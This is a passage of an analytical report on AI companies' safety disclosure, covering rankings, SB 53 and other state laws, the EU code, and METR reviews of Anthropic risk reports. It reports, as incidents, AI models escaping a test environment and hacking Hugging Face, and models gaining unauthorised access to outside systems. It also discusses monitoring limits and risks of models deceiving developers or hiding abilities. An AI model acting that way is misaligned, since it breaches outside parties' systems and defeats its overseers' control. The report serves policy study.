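Only Meta's overall score rose between the two editions. Small changes mean little, because the institute added one expert to the panel and introduced two indicators, on military use and safety incidents. For example, OpenAI's grade dropped from C+ to C on a difference of 0.03 points. The falls at xAI and DeepSeek are large enough to take more seriously.

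The grade for information sharing is a rough measure of disclosure. It covers whether a company publishes its system prompts and a behaviour specification, and how it reports serious incidents. But it also covers whether the company supports safety laws, has endorsed a call to prohibit superintelligence for now, and answers the institute's survey. A company's grade could therefore fall even if it published as much as before. This may have happened to xAI, which fell from C to D although it has documented its models more regularly since August 2025.

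The index produces new information most directly through its survey. The institute sent companies 35 questions, nearly half of them about whistleblowing policies, and published the answers in full. Five of the nine companies replied. xAI did not, for the first time since the first edition. Five companies also answered for the previous edition, which the institute called "a win for transparency" in Cumming (2025), *AI Company Safety Practices Fall Short of Public Commitments*. The number of respondents has held steady, unlike participation in the Stanford index, but outsiders most need more information about the four companies that didn't answer.

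Meta is the company most likely to have improved because of a ranking. It got an F in the first edition of the Future of Life Institute's ranking, in 2024, according to *"Future of Life Institute" AI Company Safety Assessment Report 2024*, a forum post that quotes a magazine article on the results. Max Tegmark, then the institute's president, said the purpose was "not to shame anybody". By 2026 Meta had answered the survey, published a more detailed framework and risen to fourth place.

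Meta had other reasons to do this, however. The Future of Life Institute notes that five companies, including Meta, published or updated fuller frameworks as legal deadlines in the United States and Europe approached. The press also gave Meta little credit. Axios reported its rise under the headline *AI companies retreat from safety pledges even as capabilities grow* (2026). The institute's home page lists the Summer 2026 edition among its recent projects, and no later one.

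### Pressure from the press and politicians

Public criticism sometimes gets a company to publish something within days. In May 2025, xAI's chatbot Grok began raising claims of "white genocide" in South Africa when replying to unrelated questions on X. After heavy press coverage, xAI blamed an unauthorised change to the chatbot's system prompt and began publishing its prompts on GitHub, a site for sharing code. The link between criticism and publication is unusually clear here because xAI announced the release as part of its response to the incident.

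Publishing Grok's system prompt also required little of xAI, since a system prompt is a short text that already exists and users can often extract it from a chatbot anyway. The prompt shows how xAI wants Grok to behave, but not whether the model could help with a cyberattack. Outsiders also have to trust that the published prompt is the one in use.

The evidence that outside pressure leads to disclosure is weaker for longer safety documents. xAI's late model card for Grok 4 followed complaints from researchers at rival companies, but xAI may have already planned to publish it with its final safety framework. Google's first model card for Gemini 2.5 Pro followed critical press reports, but Google had already promised more information. The British lawmakers' open letter came too late to have prompted even the full report, and at most it got Google to name an outside tester.

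Public pressure is less effective than it seems from looking only at cases where a company published something. OpenAI did not give in to similar criticism over GPT-4.1, where critics had no embarrassing incident to point to. Users could see that something had gone wrong with Grok's instructions, but they could not tell from GPT-4.1's answers whether OpenAI had tested its ability to help with biological weapons.

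## What changes when publication becomes a legal duty?

Since January 1, 2026, California's SB 53 has required the largest AI developers to publish safety frameworks and summaries of their risk assessments. New York and Illinois have passed similar laws. The European Union asks developers for much of the same information, but most of it goes to officials rather than the public. Nearly all the companies known to fall under California's law had already published a framework, so the law has changed the rules for disclosure more than it has changed how many companies publish.

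### What SB 53 requires

Two tests determine a company's legal duties. One is a compute threshold, an amount of training computation above which a duty applies. A company is a "frontier developer" if it has trained, or begun to train, a general-purpose model with more than 10^26 operations. Later fine-tuning and reinforcement learning count towards the total, according to AGORA's copy of the statute. A developer that uses 8 × 10^25 operations in its first training run and 3 × 10^25 in reinforcement learning therefore exceeds the threshold, with a total of 1.1 × 10^26. Someone who downloads the finished model and trains it a little further probably doesn't, because a frontier developer must itself use, or plan to use, the full amount.

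The other test is revenue. A frontier developer is "large" if it and its affiliates together took in more than $500 million in the previous calendar year.

Every frontier developer must publish a transparency report by the time it releases a new or substantially modified frontier model. A smaller frontier developer's report only has to give the developer's website, a way to contact it, the release date, the languages and types of output the model supports, the model's intended uses and any general restrictions on use. It does not have to include safety results. Large developers must also summarise their catastrophic-risk assessments, the results and any other steps they took to follow their framework.

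Only large developers must publish a framework. It must cover ten subjects, including thresholds for dangerous capabilities, safeguards, the use of outside assessors, protection of model weights and the risks of using models internally. The developer must review the framework every year and publish any material change, with a justification, within 30 days. xAI and Google DeepMind did not explain their 2025 revisions, an omission that would now be illegal for a large developer.

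The law would also have settled some of the 2025 arguments about missing reports, at least for models above the compute threshold. A company "deploys" a model when it makes it available for a third party to use, unless that party is mainly helping to develop or evaluate it, so Google could hardly have excused the missing report for Gemini 2.5 Pro by calling the model a preview. OpenAI could not have excused the missing report for GPT-4.1 by pointing to stronger models, because computing power, not benchmark rankings, decides what counts as a frontier model. Companies could still argue over updated models, since each company's framework explains how it decides that a model has changed enough to need a new report.

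The required risk summaries cover only catastrophic risk, which means a foreseeable and material risk of killing or seriously injuring more than 50 people, or causing over $1 billion in property damage, in a single incident. The incident must also involve a model that gives expert-level help with certain weapons, commits a cyberattack or serious crime without meaningful human oversight, or evades control. Publishing results on bias, privacy or advice about self-harm remains voluntary.

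Companies may redact what they publish to protect trade secrets, cybersecurity, public safety or national security, or to comply with other laws. They must describe what kind of material they removed and why, as far as those concerns permit, and keep the unredacted version for five years. They may not redact material because it is embarrassing or because they fear lawsuits, but each company initially decides what counts as a trade secret.

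A large developer can face a civil penalty of up to $1 million per violation for failing to publish a required document, making a materially false or misleading statement, failing to report a serious incident or failing to follow its own framework. Only the state's attorney general can sue for the penalty. The maximum per violation is 0.2% of annual revenue for a company just above the $500 million threshold and 0.005% for one with $20 billion. For companies of that size, the publicity of a lawsuit probably deters more than the fine.

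### Three invented companies

A common rule of thumb puts training computation at six times the number of parameters a model uses for each token (a short piece of text) times the number of tokens in its training data. Suppose that a large closed developer trains a model with a trillion such parameters on 80 trillion tokens, a start-up uses 500 billion parameters and 50 trillion tokens, and an open-weight developer uses 100 billion parameters and 35 trillion tokens. Under SB 53, they would have these duties:

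| | Large closed developer | Well-funded start-up | Open-weight developer |
|---|---|---|---|
| Training computation (FLOP) | 4.8 × 10^26 | 1.5 × 10^26 | 2.1 × 10^25 |
| Revenue last year | $20 billion | $60 million | $40 million |
| Safety framework | Required | Voluntary | Voluntary |
| Transparency report | Required | Required, basic facts only | Voluntary |
| Summaries of catastrophic-risk results | Required | Voluntary | Voluntary |
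| SB 53 penalty for not publishing | Up to $1 million per violation | None | None |

The start-up must publish a report, but the penalties in SB 53 apply only to large developers. Money from investors doesn't count as revenue, so even if the start-up had raised $3 billion, it could release one of the world's most capable models without publishing anything about biological weapons. If its revenue reached $900 million in 2027, it would become a large developer in January 2028. Selling a controlling stake to a big technology company could make it one sooner, because the buyer's revenue would count too.

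The open-weight developer has no duties under the law, because its training run used only about a fifth of the threshold amount of computation. This gap in coverage could matter more over time, as better training methods let developers reach the same ability with less computation. The legislature accepted the gap to avoid burdening smaller companies, and noted that models behind the frontier might later need another law. California's Department of Technology must recommend whether to update the definitions by January 1, 2027, and every year after.

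The department must consider whether outsiders can verify which companies the law covers. At present they often can't. SB 53 doesn't make a company publish its training computation, and in the 2025 transparency index, companies disclosed only about a quarter of the items on computing. Alibaba, for example, has revenue far above $500 million but had published no safety framework by June 2026. Its models might all fall below the compute threshold, or it might be breaking the law.

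A developer would not be exempt because it is based abroad. DLA Piper (2026) notes that neither California nor Illinois sets a minimum amount of activity in the state. Crowell & Moring concludes in *Illinois Imposes Transparency and Safety Obligations on Frontier AI Systems* that the state laws effectively reach any major frontier developer in the world. The states could still have difficulty collecting a fine from a company in Hangzhou.

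### New York and Illinois

New York's governor, Kathy Hochul, signed the Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act in December 2025 but objected that its broad duties lacked "adequate specificity". Amendments she signed in March 2026 brought it close to California's law, according to Davis Wright Tremaine's *NY Overhauls Transparency and Governance Requirements for Frontier AI Developers* (2026). Illinois followed in July with the Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act (SB 315). All three states use the same two tests, so the invented companies would fall into the same groups in each state.

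| | California SB 53 | New York RAISE Act | Illinois SB 315 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Takes effect | January 1, 2026 | January 1, 2027 | January 1, 2027, for most provisions |
| Large developers must publish a framework | From January 2026 | From January 2027 | From January 2028 |
| Yearly independent audit | Not required | Not required | From January 2028 |
| Large developers must file a statement with the state to operate | No | Yes | Yes, from January 2027 |

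New York's wording is slightly more demanding. A Californian framework has to describe how the company "approaches" each subject, while the *Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act*, as published by the New York State Senate, requires a detailed description of how the company "handles" it. A court might read the two requirements the same way, but New York's financial regulator can also write rules under the act and could use them to ask for more. The act's maximum penalty is $1 million for a first violation and $3 million for each later one.

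The statements that large developers must file in New York will cover details such as ownership, addresses and contacts. They will not include safety results, but a public list of filers would show which companies consider themselves covered by the law.

The audits in Illinois are the biggest addition. Starting in January 2028, or 90 days after it first qualifies if that is later, a large developer must hire an independent auditor every year. Under an earlier version of the bill, the engrossed text of the Illinois General Assembly's *Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act*, neither the auditor nor the developer could have a financial interest in the other, and payment could not depend on the result. The auditor would see unredacted documents and report whether the company had substantially complied, where it had deviated and how good its internal controls were. The company would then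 have 30 days from receiving the report to publish a summary and a redacted copy.

This would give readers an outsider's account of whether a company followed its own framework, which they rarely have now. It also goes well beyond the September 2026 White House accord, under which companies choose whether to publish what their auditors find. But because the auditor checks compliance with the law and the company's framework, a company with a vague framework could pass easily.

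California and New York both considered mandatory outside checks and dropped them. CSIS reports that New York legislators removed the requirement from the RAISE Act after fierce opposition, and that California's legislature added a similar one to SB 53 in July 2025 but later removed it. In September 2026, California passed two laws setting standards for AI auditors. Companies still don't have to hire one, according to Mondaq's *California Establishes First-in-the-Nation Framework For Verifying Independent AI Auditors*, though an audit can reduce their legal liability. Nine days later, Governor Gavin Newsom ordered officials to speed up the new system and to consider stationing government-approved verifiers inside frontier companies.

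### The European Code of Practice

The EU's AI Act has placed duties on developers of general-purpose models since August 2, 2025. A model trained with more than 10^25 operations is presumed to pose "systemic risk", which brings extra duties on safety and security. This threshold is a tenth of California's, so the invented open-weight developer would exceed it. CSIS notes that the EU can also designate smaller models as posing systemic risk. The European rules also cover more kinds of harm, including large-scale manipulation and violations of rights.

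The General-Purpose AI Code of Practice, published in July 2025, is a voluntary way to show compliance with these duties. Under its safety chapter, signatories send the AI Office, part of the European Commission, their full safety framework and a report on each covered model that includes its risk assessment and safeguards. They must publish only summaries, and only where this is necessary to assess or reduce systemic risk, and they may remove sensitive commercial information. Davis Wright Tremaine (2025) contrasts this with California, where transparency reports go on a public website.

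Amazon, Anthropic, Google, IBM, Microsoft, Mistral and OpenAI were among the companies that signed the whole code in the summer of 2025. xAI signed only the safety and security chapter and criticised other parts, especially the one on copyright. Its partial signature hardly matters for severe risks, because the safety chapter covers them. Meta refused to sign, arguing that the code created legal uncertainty and went beyond the AI Act. It must still obey the act and show in some other way that it does.

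Whether a company signed the code has been a poor guide to whether it publishes a safety framework. Mistral accepted the whole code but had still published no framework by June 2026. Meta rejected it and later published a more detailed framework than it had before. The code allows companies to send material to the AI Office without making it public, so Mistral may have disclosed a good deal that the public can't see.

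The act lets the Commission fine developers of general-purpose models from August 2, 2026, by up to 3% of worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. For the invented developer with $20 billion in revenue, 3% is $600 million, which is 600 times California's maximum for one violation. By early December, the Commission had held these powers for only four months, so there is little evidence yet of how it will use them.

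### Did the laws produce new disclosure?

Several companies published or revised frameworks around the time that legal duties began:

| Date | Document | Company's first framework | Nearest legal date |
|---|---|---|---|
| August 20, 2025 | xAI's final Risk Management Framework | Draft in February 2025 | EU duties began August 2, 2025 |
| December 2025 | Anthropic's Frontier Compliance Framework | September 2023 | SB 53 took effect January 1, 2026 |
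| April 2026 | Google's Frontier Safety Framework, version 3.1 | By August 2024 | EU fines possible from August 2, 2026 |
| April 2026 | Meta's Advanced AI Scaling Framework | By March 2025 | EU fines possible from August 2, 2026 |
| May 28, 2026 | OpenAI's Frontier Governance Framework | By August 2024 | EU fines possible from August 2, 2026 |

The dates alone are weak evidence that legal deadlines prompted these companies to publish. Anthropic issued nine versions of its voluntary policy in 34 months, or about one every four months, so one of them was likely to fall near any legal deadline. Meta's and Google's April revisions came almost four months before the nearest date in the table. xAI had other reasons to finish its framework in August 2025, including the overdue promise it made in Seoul and the criticism over Grok 4.

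The evidence is better for Anthropic and OpenAI, because both wrote their documents explicitly to comply with the law. OpenAI's *Frontier Governance Framework* is both its SB 53 framework and the public summary of the longer framework it must have under the European code. OpenAI also kept its Preparedness Framework for practices that go beyond legal requirements, much as Anthropic kept its Responsible Scaling Policy.

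All five companies in the table had published before. Brookings, a Washington think tank, estimated that SB 53 covered about five to eight companies and named OpenAI, Anthropic, Google DeepMind, Meta and Microsoft. All five had published frameworks before California passed the law. METR's count of Seoul signatories with a framework stayed at twelve, and Alibaba, DeepSeek, Mistral and Z.ai still had none in June 2026. A company outside these lists may have started publishing because of the law, but no clear case is known. On this evidence, SB 53 mainly made existing practice mandatory.

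CSIS found that the most demanding state proposals failed, while the modest ones that mirrored what companies already did became law. California's SB 1047, for example, would have required developers to be able to shut a model down completely, and it was vetoed.

The laws seem to have changed some of what companies write. In April 2025, OpenAI dropped persuasion from the risks it tracked under its Preparedness Framework. Its new framework for legal compliance brings back a version of that risk, "harmful manipulation", which the European code covers. OpenAI calls its approach exploratory, has set no risk levels for it, and thinks monitoring after release may work better than testing beforehand. This disclosure is thin, but it puts the company's position on the record. The new framework also uses SB 53's thresholds for severe harm, which are far lower than those in the Preparedness Framework.

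Other parts are less specific than the voluntary document. OpenAI sets out three tiers of ability for cyberattacks, weapons and loss of control, but it promises "appropriate" safeguards for each without specifying which safeguards apply to which tier. It also describes most of the loss-of-control tiers as exploratory.

Having two safety documents could leave some of a company's promises outside the law. SB 53 penalises a large developer for breaking its "frontier AI framework", and OpenAI has now designated the Frontier Governance Framework as that document. Breaking a stricter promise in the Preparedness Framework might no longer violate the law, though misleading the public about it still could. A month after SB 53 took effect, Anthropic was likewise able to drop its commitment to pause unilaterally. The law lets companies drop such commitments but makes it harder to do so quietly.

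Evidence about individual models is harder to interpret. xAI has published cards much more regularly since August 2025, but this began a month before California enacted SB 53. OpenAI released GPT-4.1 without a system card but published one with GPT-5.3-Codex in February 2026. Critics still objected, but this time they could use what OpenAI had published to argue about whether the company had followed its own rules.

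### Alleged breaches

GPT-5.3-Codex is a programming model, and the first that OpenAI classed as "high" risk for cyberattacks. The Midas Project, a watchdog group, alleged that OpenAI had released it without safeguards that its Preparedness Framework required. These safeguards protect against misbehavior by the model itself, such as deceiving its developers, sabotaging safety research or hiding its abilities. The group argued that SB 53 had made the framework legally binding, according to *OpenAI disputes watchdog’s claim it violated California’s new AI safety law* (Nolan, 2026).

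OpenAI replied that it was confident it had complied. It said the safeguards were necessary only when a model combined high cyber risk with long-range autonomy, the ability to work independently for long periods, and that its tests and experts had found no such autonomy in this model. It also called the framework's wording ambiguous and said it had clarified the meaning in the system card.

There are separate disagreements about what the framework meant and about the evidence. Nathan Calvin of Encode, an advocacy group, thought the framework was clear and OpenAI had not followed it. On the evidence, OpenAI acknowledged that it had no definitive way to measure long-range autonomy and relied on proxies, and the Midas Project pointed out that an earlier, weaker OpenAI model already led benchmarks for autonomous work.

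OpenAI's position on the wording would be stronger if it had clarified the framework before needing to rely on the clarification. SB 53 excuses misleading statements made reasonably and in good faith, but that exception doesn't cover breaking a framework. A court would still have to decide what the rule meant, because OpenAI could hardly have broken it if it never applied. The attorney general's office told Nolan that it could not confirm or deny any investigation, and it has announced no action over the model, so the claim that OpenAI broke its framework remains an allegation.

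California has acted publicly over a different matter, a July 2026 incident in which OpenAI models escaped from a test environment, got onto the internet and hacked into Hugging Face. Attorney General Rob Bonta announced an investigation in August and served a subpoena at the end of September. His office said it was also monitoring the wider industry's compliance with state law (*As Part of Ongoing Investigation, Attorney General Bonta Serves Investigative Subpoena*, 2026). OpenAI said it would provide information and had strengthened its safeguards, notified affected organisations and published its findings, according to CBS News' *California attorney general subpoenas OpenAI over incidents involving its AI models*.

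Bonta sued OpenAI on November 16. His office's *It's the Golden State, not the Wild West* (2026) accuses the company of misleading and endangering the public by testing advanced models without adequate safeguards. The claims are public nuisance and unfair or fraudulent business practices, according to the Los Angeles Times' *California sues OpenAI, alleges it endangered the public* (2026). The case is important for AI developers, but California could have brought both claims before SB 53 existed, so it is weak evidence that a disclosure law can be enforced effectively.

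SB 53 may also fit the incident poorly. Most of its definitions of a critical safety incident involve death, injury or catastrophic harm. Another covers a model that deceives its developer to get around controls, but only if this shows a materially greater catastrophic risk. OpenAI has since asked California to strengthen the law. Engadget's *OpenAI calls for California to strengthen its AI safety laws* reports that the company wants developers to monitor models during training and testing for conduct that could breach another organisation's security and expose confidential information.

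### The case for disclosure laws, and the objections

Supporters of disclosure laws argue that governments don't yet know enough to write detailed safety rules. Acting too early could lock in bad rules, but waiting could leave people exposed. *Trust but Verify*, a Carnegie Endowment report (Singer, Bateman and colleagues, 2026), presents SB 53 as a way out of this dilemma. In its account, companies design their own risk management, since they have most of the expertise, and publish the evidence for public bodies to check. Legislators can then base later rules on what they learn.

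This is a persuasive reason to require publication, but so far California has trusted companies much more than it has checked their claims. Singer and colleagues themselves conclude that the state needs better ways to evaluate models, fuller information on serious incidents, and a plan for AI that automates AI research. They note that officials still have to decide how detailed a framework must be and which companies the policies should cover. Several contributors moved to jobs at Anthropic, OpenAI or the California agency that receives companies' reports, so they know the subject well but are not all outside observers.

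The most serious objection is that companies may comply formally and change little else. Tyler Johnston, founder of the Midas Project, described the law's floor as very low, since a company basically has to adopt a plan of its choice, be honest about it and not violate it. The penalties could even encourage vague commitments. If one company promises ten specific safeguards and delivers nine, while another promises "appropriate" safeguards and delivers four, only the first has clearly broken its framework, though it is probably the safer of the two.

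New York's regulator could reduce this problem by specifying what a framework must contain, and auditors in Illinois could help by exposing promises that are too vague to check. Both measures would also make the laws more expensive to follow.

Opponents already object to the cost. According to UC Davis Graduate School of Management's *Trump's Proposed National AI Framework Faces Uphill Battle*, President Trump's executive order on state AI laws claims that 50 different sets of rules would slow innovation and be especially hard on start-ups. Levi, Ridgway and colleagues (2026), of the law firm Skadden, also describe a growing patchwork of state laws in *Illinois Enacts AI Safety Law*. The argument about start-ups is weak for these three laws, because a company below the revenue threshold has to publish a few basic facts at most. Most of the companies with heavier duties had already written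 the kind of documents the laws require. The objection would be stronger for large developers if more states adopted different definitions, audits and filing rules.

R Street Institute's *AI Policy Contagion* makes a related complaint, that states copy one another's mandates before anyone knows whether they work. Its example is a Californian law on labelling AI-generated content, which other states imitated even though Governor Newsom had asked the legislature to fix it before it took effect. Labelling is a different subject, but the timing of the frontier laws supports the complaint. Hochul signed New York's first version before SB 53 took effect. Illinois had six months of experience to draw on, but little had happened in that time.

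Federal preemption, in which national law overrides state law, could remove these duties. An executive order in December 2025 created a task force to challenge state AI laws in court and outlined limits on federal funding for states with laws the administration considered onerous. CSIS reports that in March 2026 the White House recommended that Congress override such laws. An executive order cannot repeal a state law by itself. Fortune (2026) reports that Illinois legislators passed their bill despite the threat, with nearly unanimous support from both parties. SB 53 gives way to any federal law that preempts it.

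A federal law's effect on disclosure would depend on what replaced the state rules. If Congress only banned state regulation, publication would become voluntary again in the United States, though European duties would remain. According to the Institute for Security and Technology, OpenAI proposed in June 2026 that Congress instead write the main parts of the California, New York and Illinois laws into national law, an approach OpenAI called "reverse federalism". That would give companies one set of rules and keep publication compulsory. If Congress also kept the states' two thresholds, the law would still leave out the start-up with $3 billion in funding and the open-weight developer just below the frontier.

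## Does confidential reporting to governments replace publication?

Developers also share safety information privately, with government officials and with reviewers they choose. Officials may therefore know much more than the public about a model's risks. The companies using these channels do not seem to be publishing less, but the main American channel has existed for only four months, so it is too early to tell.

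### Who receives what

President Trump created the newest channel for confidential reporting with an executive order on June 2, 2026 (Washington Examiner, *Trump signs AI order creating voluntary system for early government access*, 2026). He told federal agencies to develop classified tests of models' hacking abilities and a voluntary framework for reviewing the most capable models before release. The order ruled out mandatory licensing, according to the law firm Taft's *President Trump Signs Executive Order Seeking Government Review of AI Models*.

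Under the executive order, the director of the National Security Agency decides which models count as "covered frontier models". A developer can ask whether its model qualifies and give the government access for up to 30 days before releasing the model to "other trusted partners" (Morrison Foerster's *Trump Issues Executive Order Seeking to Promote Collaboration with AI Developers* (2026)). Because the tests measure hacking ability, a model that is dangerous mainly in biology might not qualify.

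The agencies finished the framework by August 1. Three days later, officials told a handful of invited companies that the government would not publish it, according to Semafor's *White House’s AI framework close-hold fuels industry concerns*. CBS News' *White House framework for testing AI models remains hidden* reports that neither the government nor the companies have to release the results of a review, or even say that a company took part. OpenAI's participation is public because its chief executive, Sam Altman, said the company had submitted its Astra model.

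Protect Democracy, a nonprofit, sued four federal offices on September 1 to learn the framework's contents, participants and legal basis (Allen, 2026, *Uncovering the Trump administration's secret rules for AI model release*). The government soon handed over 132 pages, which revealed very little, according to Marcus (2026, *Secret US AI evaluation framework has been partly revealed*). It later declined to produce key documents despite its September agreement with the group (The Information, *Trump Administration Refuses to Release Information on AI Testing Framework*).

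Britain's AI Security Institute tests models that developers make available to it and publishes some of its findings. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026) refers to a public report by the institute on an incident during its testing of Claude Mythos 5. The public may learn late that the institute has tested a model, as happened with Gemini 2.5 Pro.

| Channel | Who receives the information | What the developer provides | What the public learns |
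|---|---|---|---|
| US pre-release framework | Federal agencies | Access to a model for up to 30 days before wider release | Whatever the government or company chooses to reveal |
| Filings under SB 53 | California's emergency office | Summaries of the risks from models used internally | Nothing from the filings, which are exempt from public-records requests |
| UK testing agreements | UK AI Security Institute | Access to models for testing | Some findings |
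| Reviews of Anthropic's risk reports | METR | A fuller version of the report, sometimes with other internal data | METR's conclusions and the evidence Anthropic lets it publish |

METR's reviews are the most useful of these for studying what developers keep confidential, because METR reads the private material and then publishes its opinion of the public version.

### What METR learned from Anthropic's private report

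Anthropic published a redacted version of its August 2026 risk report and gave METR the internal version. METR's researchers reviewed the chapter on misalignment, which covers the danger that a model will act against its developer's intentions while doing important work (Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes, 2026, *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report*). Anthropic had raised its rating of this risk from "very low" to "low", according to *Anthropic's August 2026 Risk Report* (2026), a blog post about the report's security findings.

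The public version, Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026), has an appendix on how the company monitors its models. The appendix includes a section on important limitations, but Anthropic left out specific examples of weaknesses. After reading those examples, Jurkovic and colleagues thought the monitoring was weaker than the public evidence suggested.

The omission did not change the overall rating. METR's best guess was that the risk was indeed low, mainly because the models had limited abilities rather than because of Anthropic's safeguards or alignment training. It called the report "far from adequate for confidently ruling out misalignment" and was not confident that Anthropic's methods would detect a higher risk. The omission will matter more as models improve, because once a model is capable enough to cause a catastrophe, the argument for safety will depend much more on monitoring, and the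 public version was too reassuring about monitoring.

From METR's review, readers can tell that they should lower their opinion of the monitoring, but not by how much. To take an invented example, suppose the public text led readers to believe that monitoring would catch 95 of every 100 dangerous actions. If the true figure were 94, 6 actions would get through instead of the expected 5. If it were 80, 20 would get through.

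METR's information was also limited, because Jurkovic and colleagues relied entirely on the internal report, which was Anthropic's own account of its monitoring. Anthropic could have vetoed the review or redacted any part of it, but did neither. After receiving Anthropic's comments, METR made only minor changes, none of which affected its conclusions.

Private evidence can also make a company look better. The February report alone did not persuade METR that the risk from automated research was "very low", but other evidence did. Readers therefore can't correct for redactions by always assuming the worst or always assuming that the company has good evidence it can't share.

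METR then reviewed the August report's section on automated research, with access to much more internal data than before. Anthropic had said publicly that AI was speeding up its research significantly, "but not yet by a factor of 2". Brinsa (2026) explains in *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* that Anthropic was less certain in the private version. Its central estimate was just under two, which it thought was more likely too high than too low, but it considered a factor above two plausible. METR calculated a factor of 1.97 from one of the private indicators and suggested that "roughly two" would have been more informative.

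The two versions are consistent, but they give quite different impressions of how close Anthropic was to a factor of two. In its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), METR agreed that the catastrophic risk from Anthropic's mid-July models was low, and also thought the models might already have crossed the company's early warning threshold.

### The case for keeping information private

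Officials have some of the same reasons for secrecy as companies, including the risk that hazardous details could help an attacker. The White House says tests related to national security could contain classified information, according to TechRadar's *Federal agencies sued amid allegations Trump admin could be using AI framework*.

Information can also be dangerous to publish because it would help competitors. For METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR had found most informative. Sam McCandlish, an Anthropic co-founder, acknowledged that this made METR's work harder to check, but argued that explaining exactly what was speeding up the company's research could give others "a roadmap" for going faster (quoted in ETV Bharat, *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls*,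 2026). The redactions also protect Anthropic's commercial advantage, so it is hard to tell how much safety motivated them.

This assessment gives some support to the argument that confidentiality makes companies more candid. Anthropic let METR interview its researchers and see benchmark scores for unreleased models, information that companies rarely publish. The public learned that METR thought Anthropic was probably improving its models on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as before, but would not have been surprised by a figure of 1.3 or three times. Without confidentiality, METR would probably have seen much less, and the public would probably have had no outside estimate.

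### The case against

The strongest objection is that nobody else can check the result, so the public has to trust both the company and the reviewer, whom the company usually chooses. Mother Jones' *The AI safety community is increasingly freaked out. Should they be?* (2026) reports that critics doubt METR can act as a check on Anthropic while depending on its cooperation. Reuters found that Anthropic and OpenAI sought significant control over what outside reviewers could publish (NDTV's *Anthropic Grants Outside Evaluator METR Employee-Level Access In AI Safety Push*).

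Anthropic has since given up some of that control. On October 15, 2026, it announced in *An update on independent evaluators* that it was giving a METR team access similar to an employee's. Six METR staff have company laptops and office space. Anthropic can no longer veto their findings on its risks, incidents and practices. It can still require narrow redactions, but METR can publicly challenge them without revealing the redacted content.

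Other reviewers have less freedom. SecureBio, a biosecurity nonprofit reviewing the August report's chapter on chemical and biological weapons, still needs Anthropic's approval to publish. According to UA.News' *Anthropic grants six METR researchers employee-level access*, Anthropic compares METR to the inspectors that regulators place permanently in large banks. The comparison overstates METR's independence, because a bank can't choose its regulator or end the inspections.

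In *Evidence about risk should be transparent*, Ajeya Cotra (2026), who works at METR but was writing in a personal capacity, makes a different argument for publishing the evidence. She points out that researchers have no settled methods for measuring whether an AI system might try to escape human control. In a mature field, an inspector can check a company against an agreed standard. AI researchers are still working out what the standard should be, and they can't do that if all they see is a trusted reviewer's verdict. This seems right to me, and it applies even if the reviewer is completely independent.

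Confidential results also make companies hard to compare, though a reviewer with access to several companies can help. Early in 2026, Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI took part in a pilot assessment of the risks from AI agents they used internally. METR's *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* (2026) states that, except where noted, the companies redacted nothing important to its conclusions. The federal framework offers no such public account, so two companies could get opposite results without their customers knowing.

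The secrecy of the framework's rules may also keep companies that officials did not invite to the August briefing from opting in, because they don't know enough about what they would be agreeing to, Semafor reports. The framework covers only models whose code developers do not release, according to Allen, which leaves out many of the developers that publish least about severe risks.

Secrecy makes it harder even for legislators to find out what a company has already reported. After Anthropic disclosed that its models had broken into outside systems during tests, Rep. Greg Casar's office (2026) had to ask the company which events it had disclosed to a government body, an affected party or the public.

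Test details need secrecy much more than the rules do. Homeland Security News Wire's *The White House’s Secret AI Testing Framework Threatens Trust and Innovation* accepts that officials should withhold anything that could aid a cyberattack, but argues there is no reason to hide the definition of a covered model or the criteria for judging one. Publishing these would let every developer see whether it should take part. It would also make favouritism easier to detect, which matters when officials can influence which models reach the market.

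### Have companies published less?

If confidential reporting were replacing publication, companies that share models with the government should publish less than they did before the June order. OpenAI reported dangerous-capability results for GPT-5.5 before the order and published a system card for Astra after it. Zvi Mowshowitz read the Astra card as evidence that something was badly wrong at OpenAI, so the company had not removed everything unflattering from it.

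Anthropic also continued to publish. Its February risk report ran to about 100 pages, and its August report was almost twice as long. More pages don't necessarily mean more useful information, but Anthropic added several unflattering disclosures, including that it had run contractor exchanges without bioweapon filters.

These comparisons are weak evidence because they cover two companies and a few documents, and only OpenAI's participation in the framework is clear from Altman's statement. Under SB 53, large developers also could not legally have stopped publishing altogether. If confidential reporting were replacing publication, the change would probably appear first in disclosures the law leaves voluntary, such as the detail in Anthropic's risk reports.

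The amount of redaction is a poor measure of how far confidential reporting has replaced publication. Anthropic was already redacting reports before the order, including its October 2025 pilot report. For a later report on Claude Opus 4.6, METR (2026) received five passages that were missing from the public version. By November 2026, Anthropic was redacting most of the evidence METR considered most informative, but METR was also seeing far more evidence. Much of that evidence would probably have stayed inside the company without the review.

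Anthropic could still have published more of what it gave METR. Its August report includes an assessment by its AI model, Claude, which identified one fully redacted incident as among the most informative about the models' alignment. Claude argued that Anthropic could have included a less specific account of the incident, and Anthropic called Claude's criticisms fair, The Next Web reports.

Confidential reporting has added to the public record in at least one case. In July, Anthropic announced that a search of about 141,000 test transcripts had found three incidents in which its models gained unauthorised access to outside systems. In August, while gathering transcripts to share with METR, its staff found some that the search had missed. These contained a fourth incident, from January, which Anthropic then made public. It also widened the search to about 481 million transcripts and found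 no other cases as serious.

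## What happened to disclosure in other industries?

Researchers have studied public disclosure by food makers, restaurants, drug developers and chemical companies. Disclosure spread furthest when an outsider measured quality or acted as a gatekeeper, who could refuse a company something it wanted unless it disclosed.

| Case | What moved disclosure | Agreed measure of quality | Where people see it | Gatekeeper |
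|---|---|---|---|---|
| Salad dressing labels | Competition, then a legal duty | Grams of fat | On the bottle | None |
| Restaurant hygiene grades | County inspections and a standard card | Score out of 100 | In the window | None |
| Clinical-trial registration | Journals' refusal to publish unregistered trials | Standard fields to fill in | In a public database | Medical journals |
| Responsible Care (chemicals) | Membership of a trade association | None for the scheme's codes | Rarely | An association that expelled nobody |
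| Frontier AI | Pledges, public pressure and a few laws | None for severe risks | Mostly in long reports | Several candidates |

### Salad dressing

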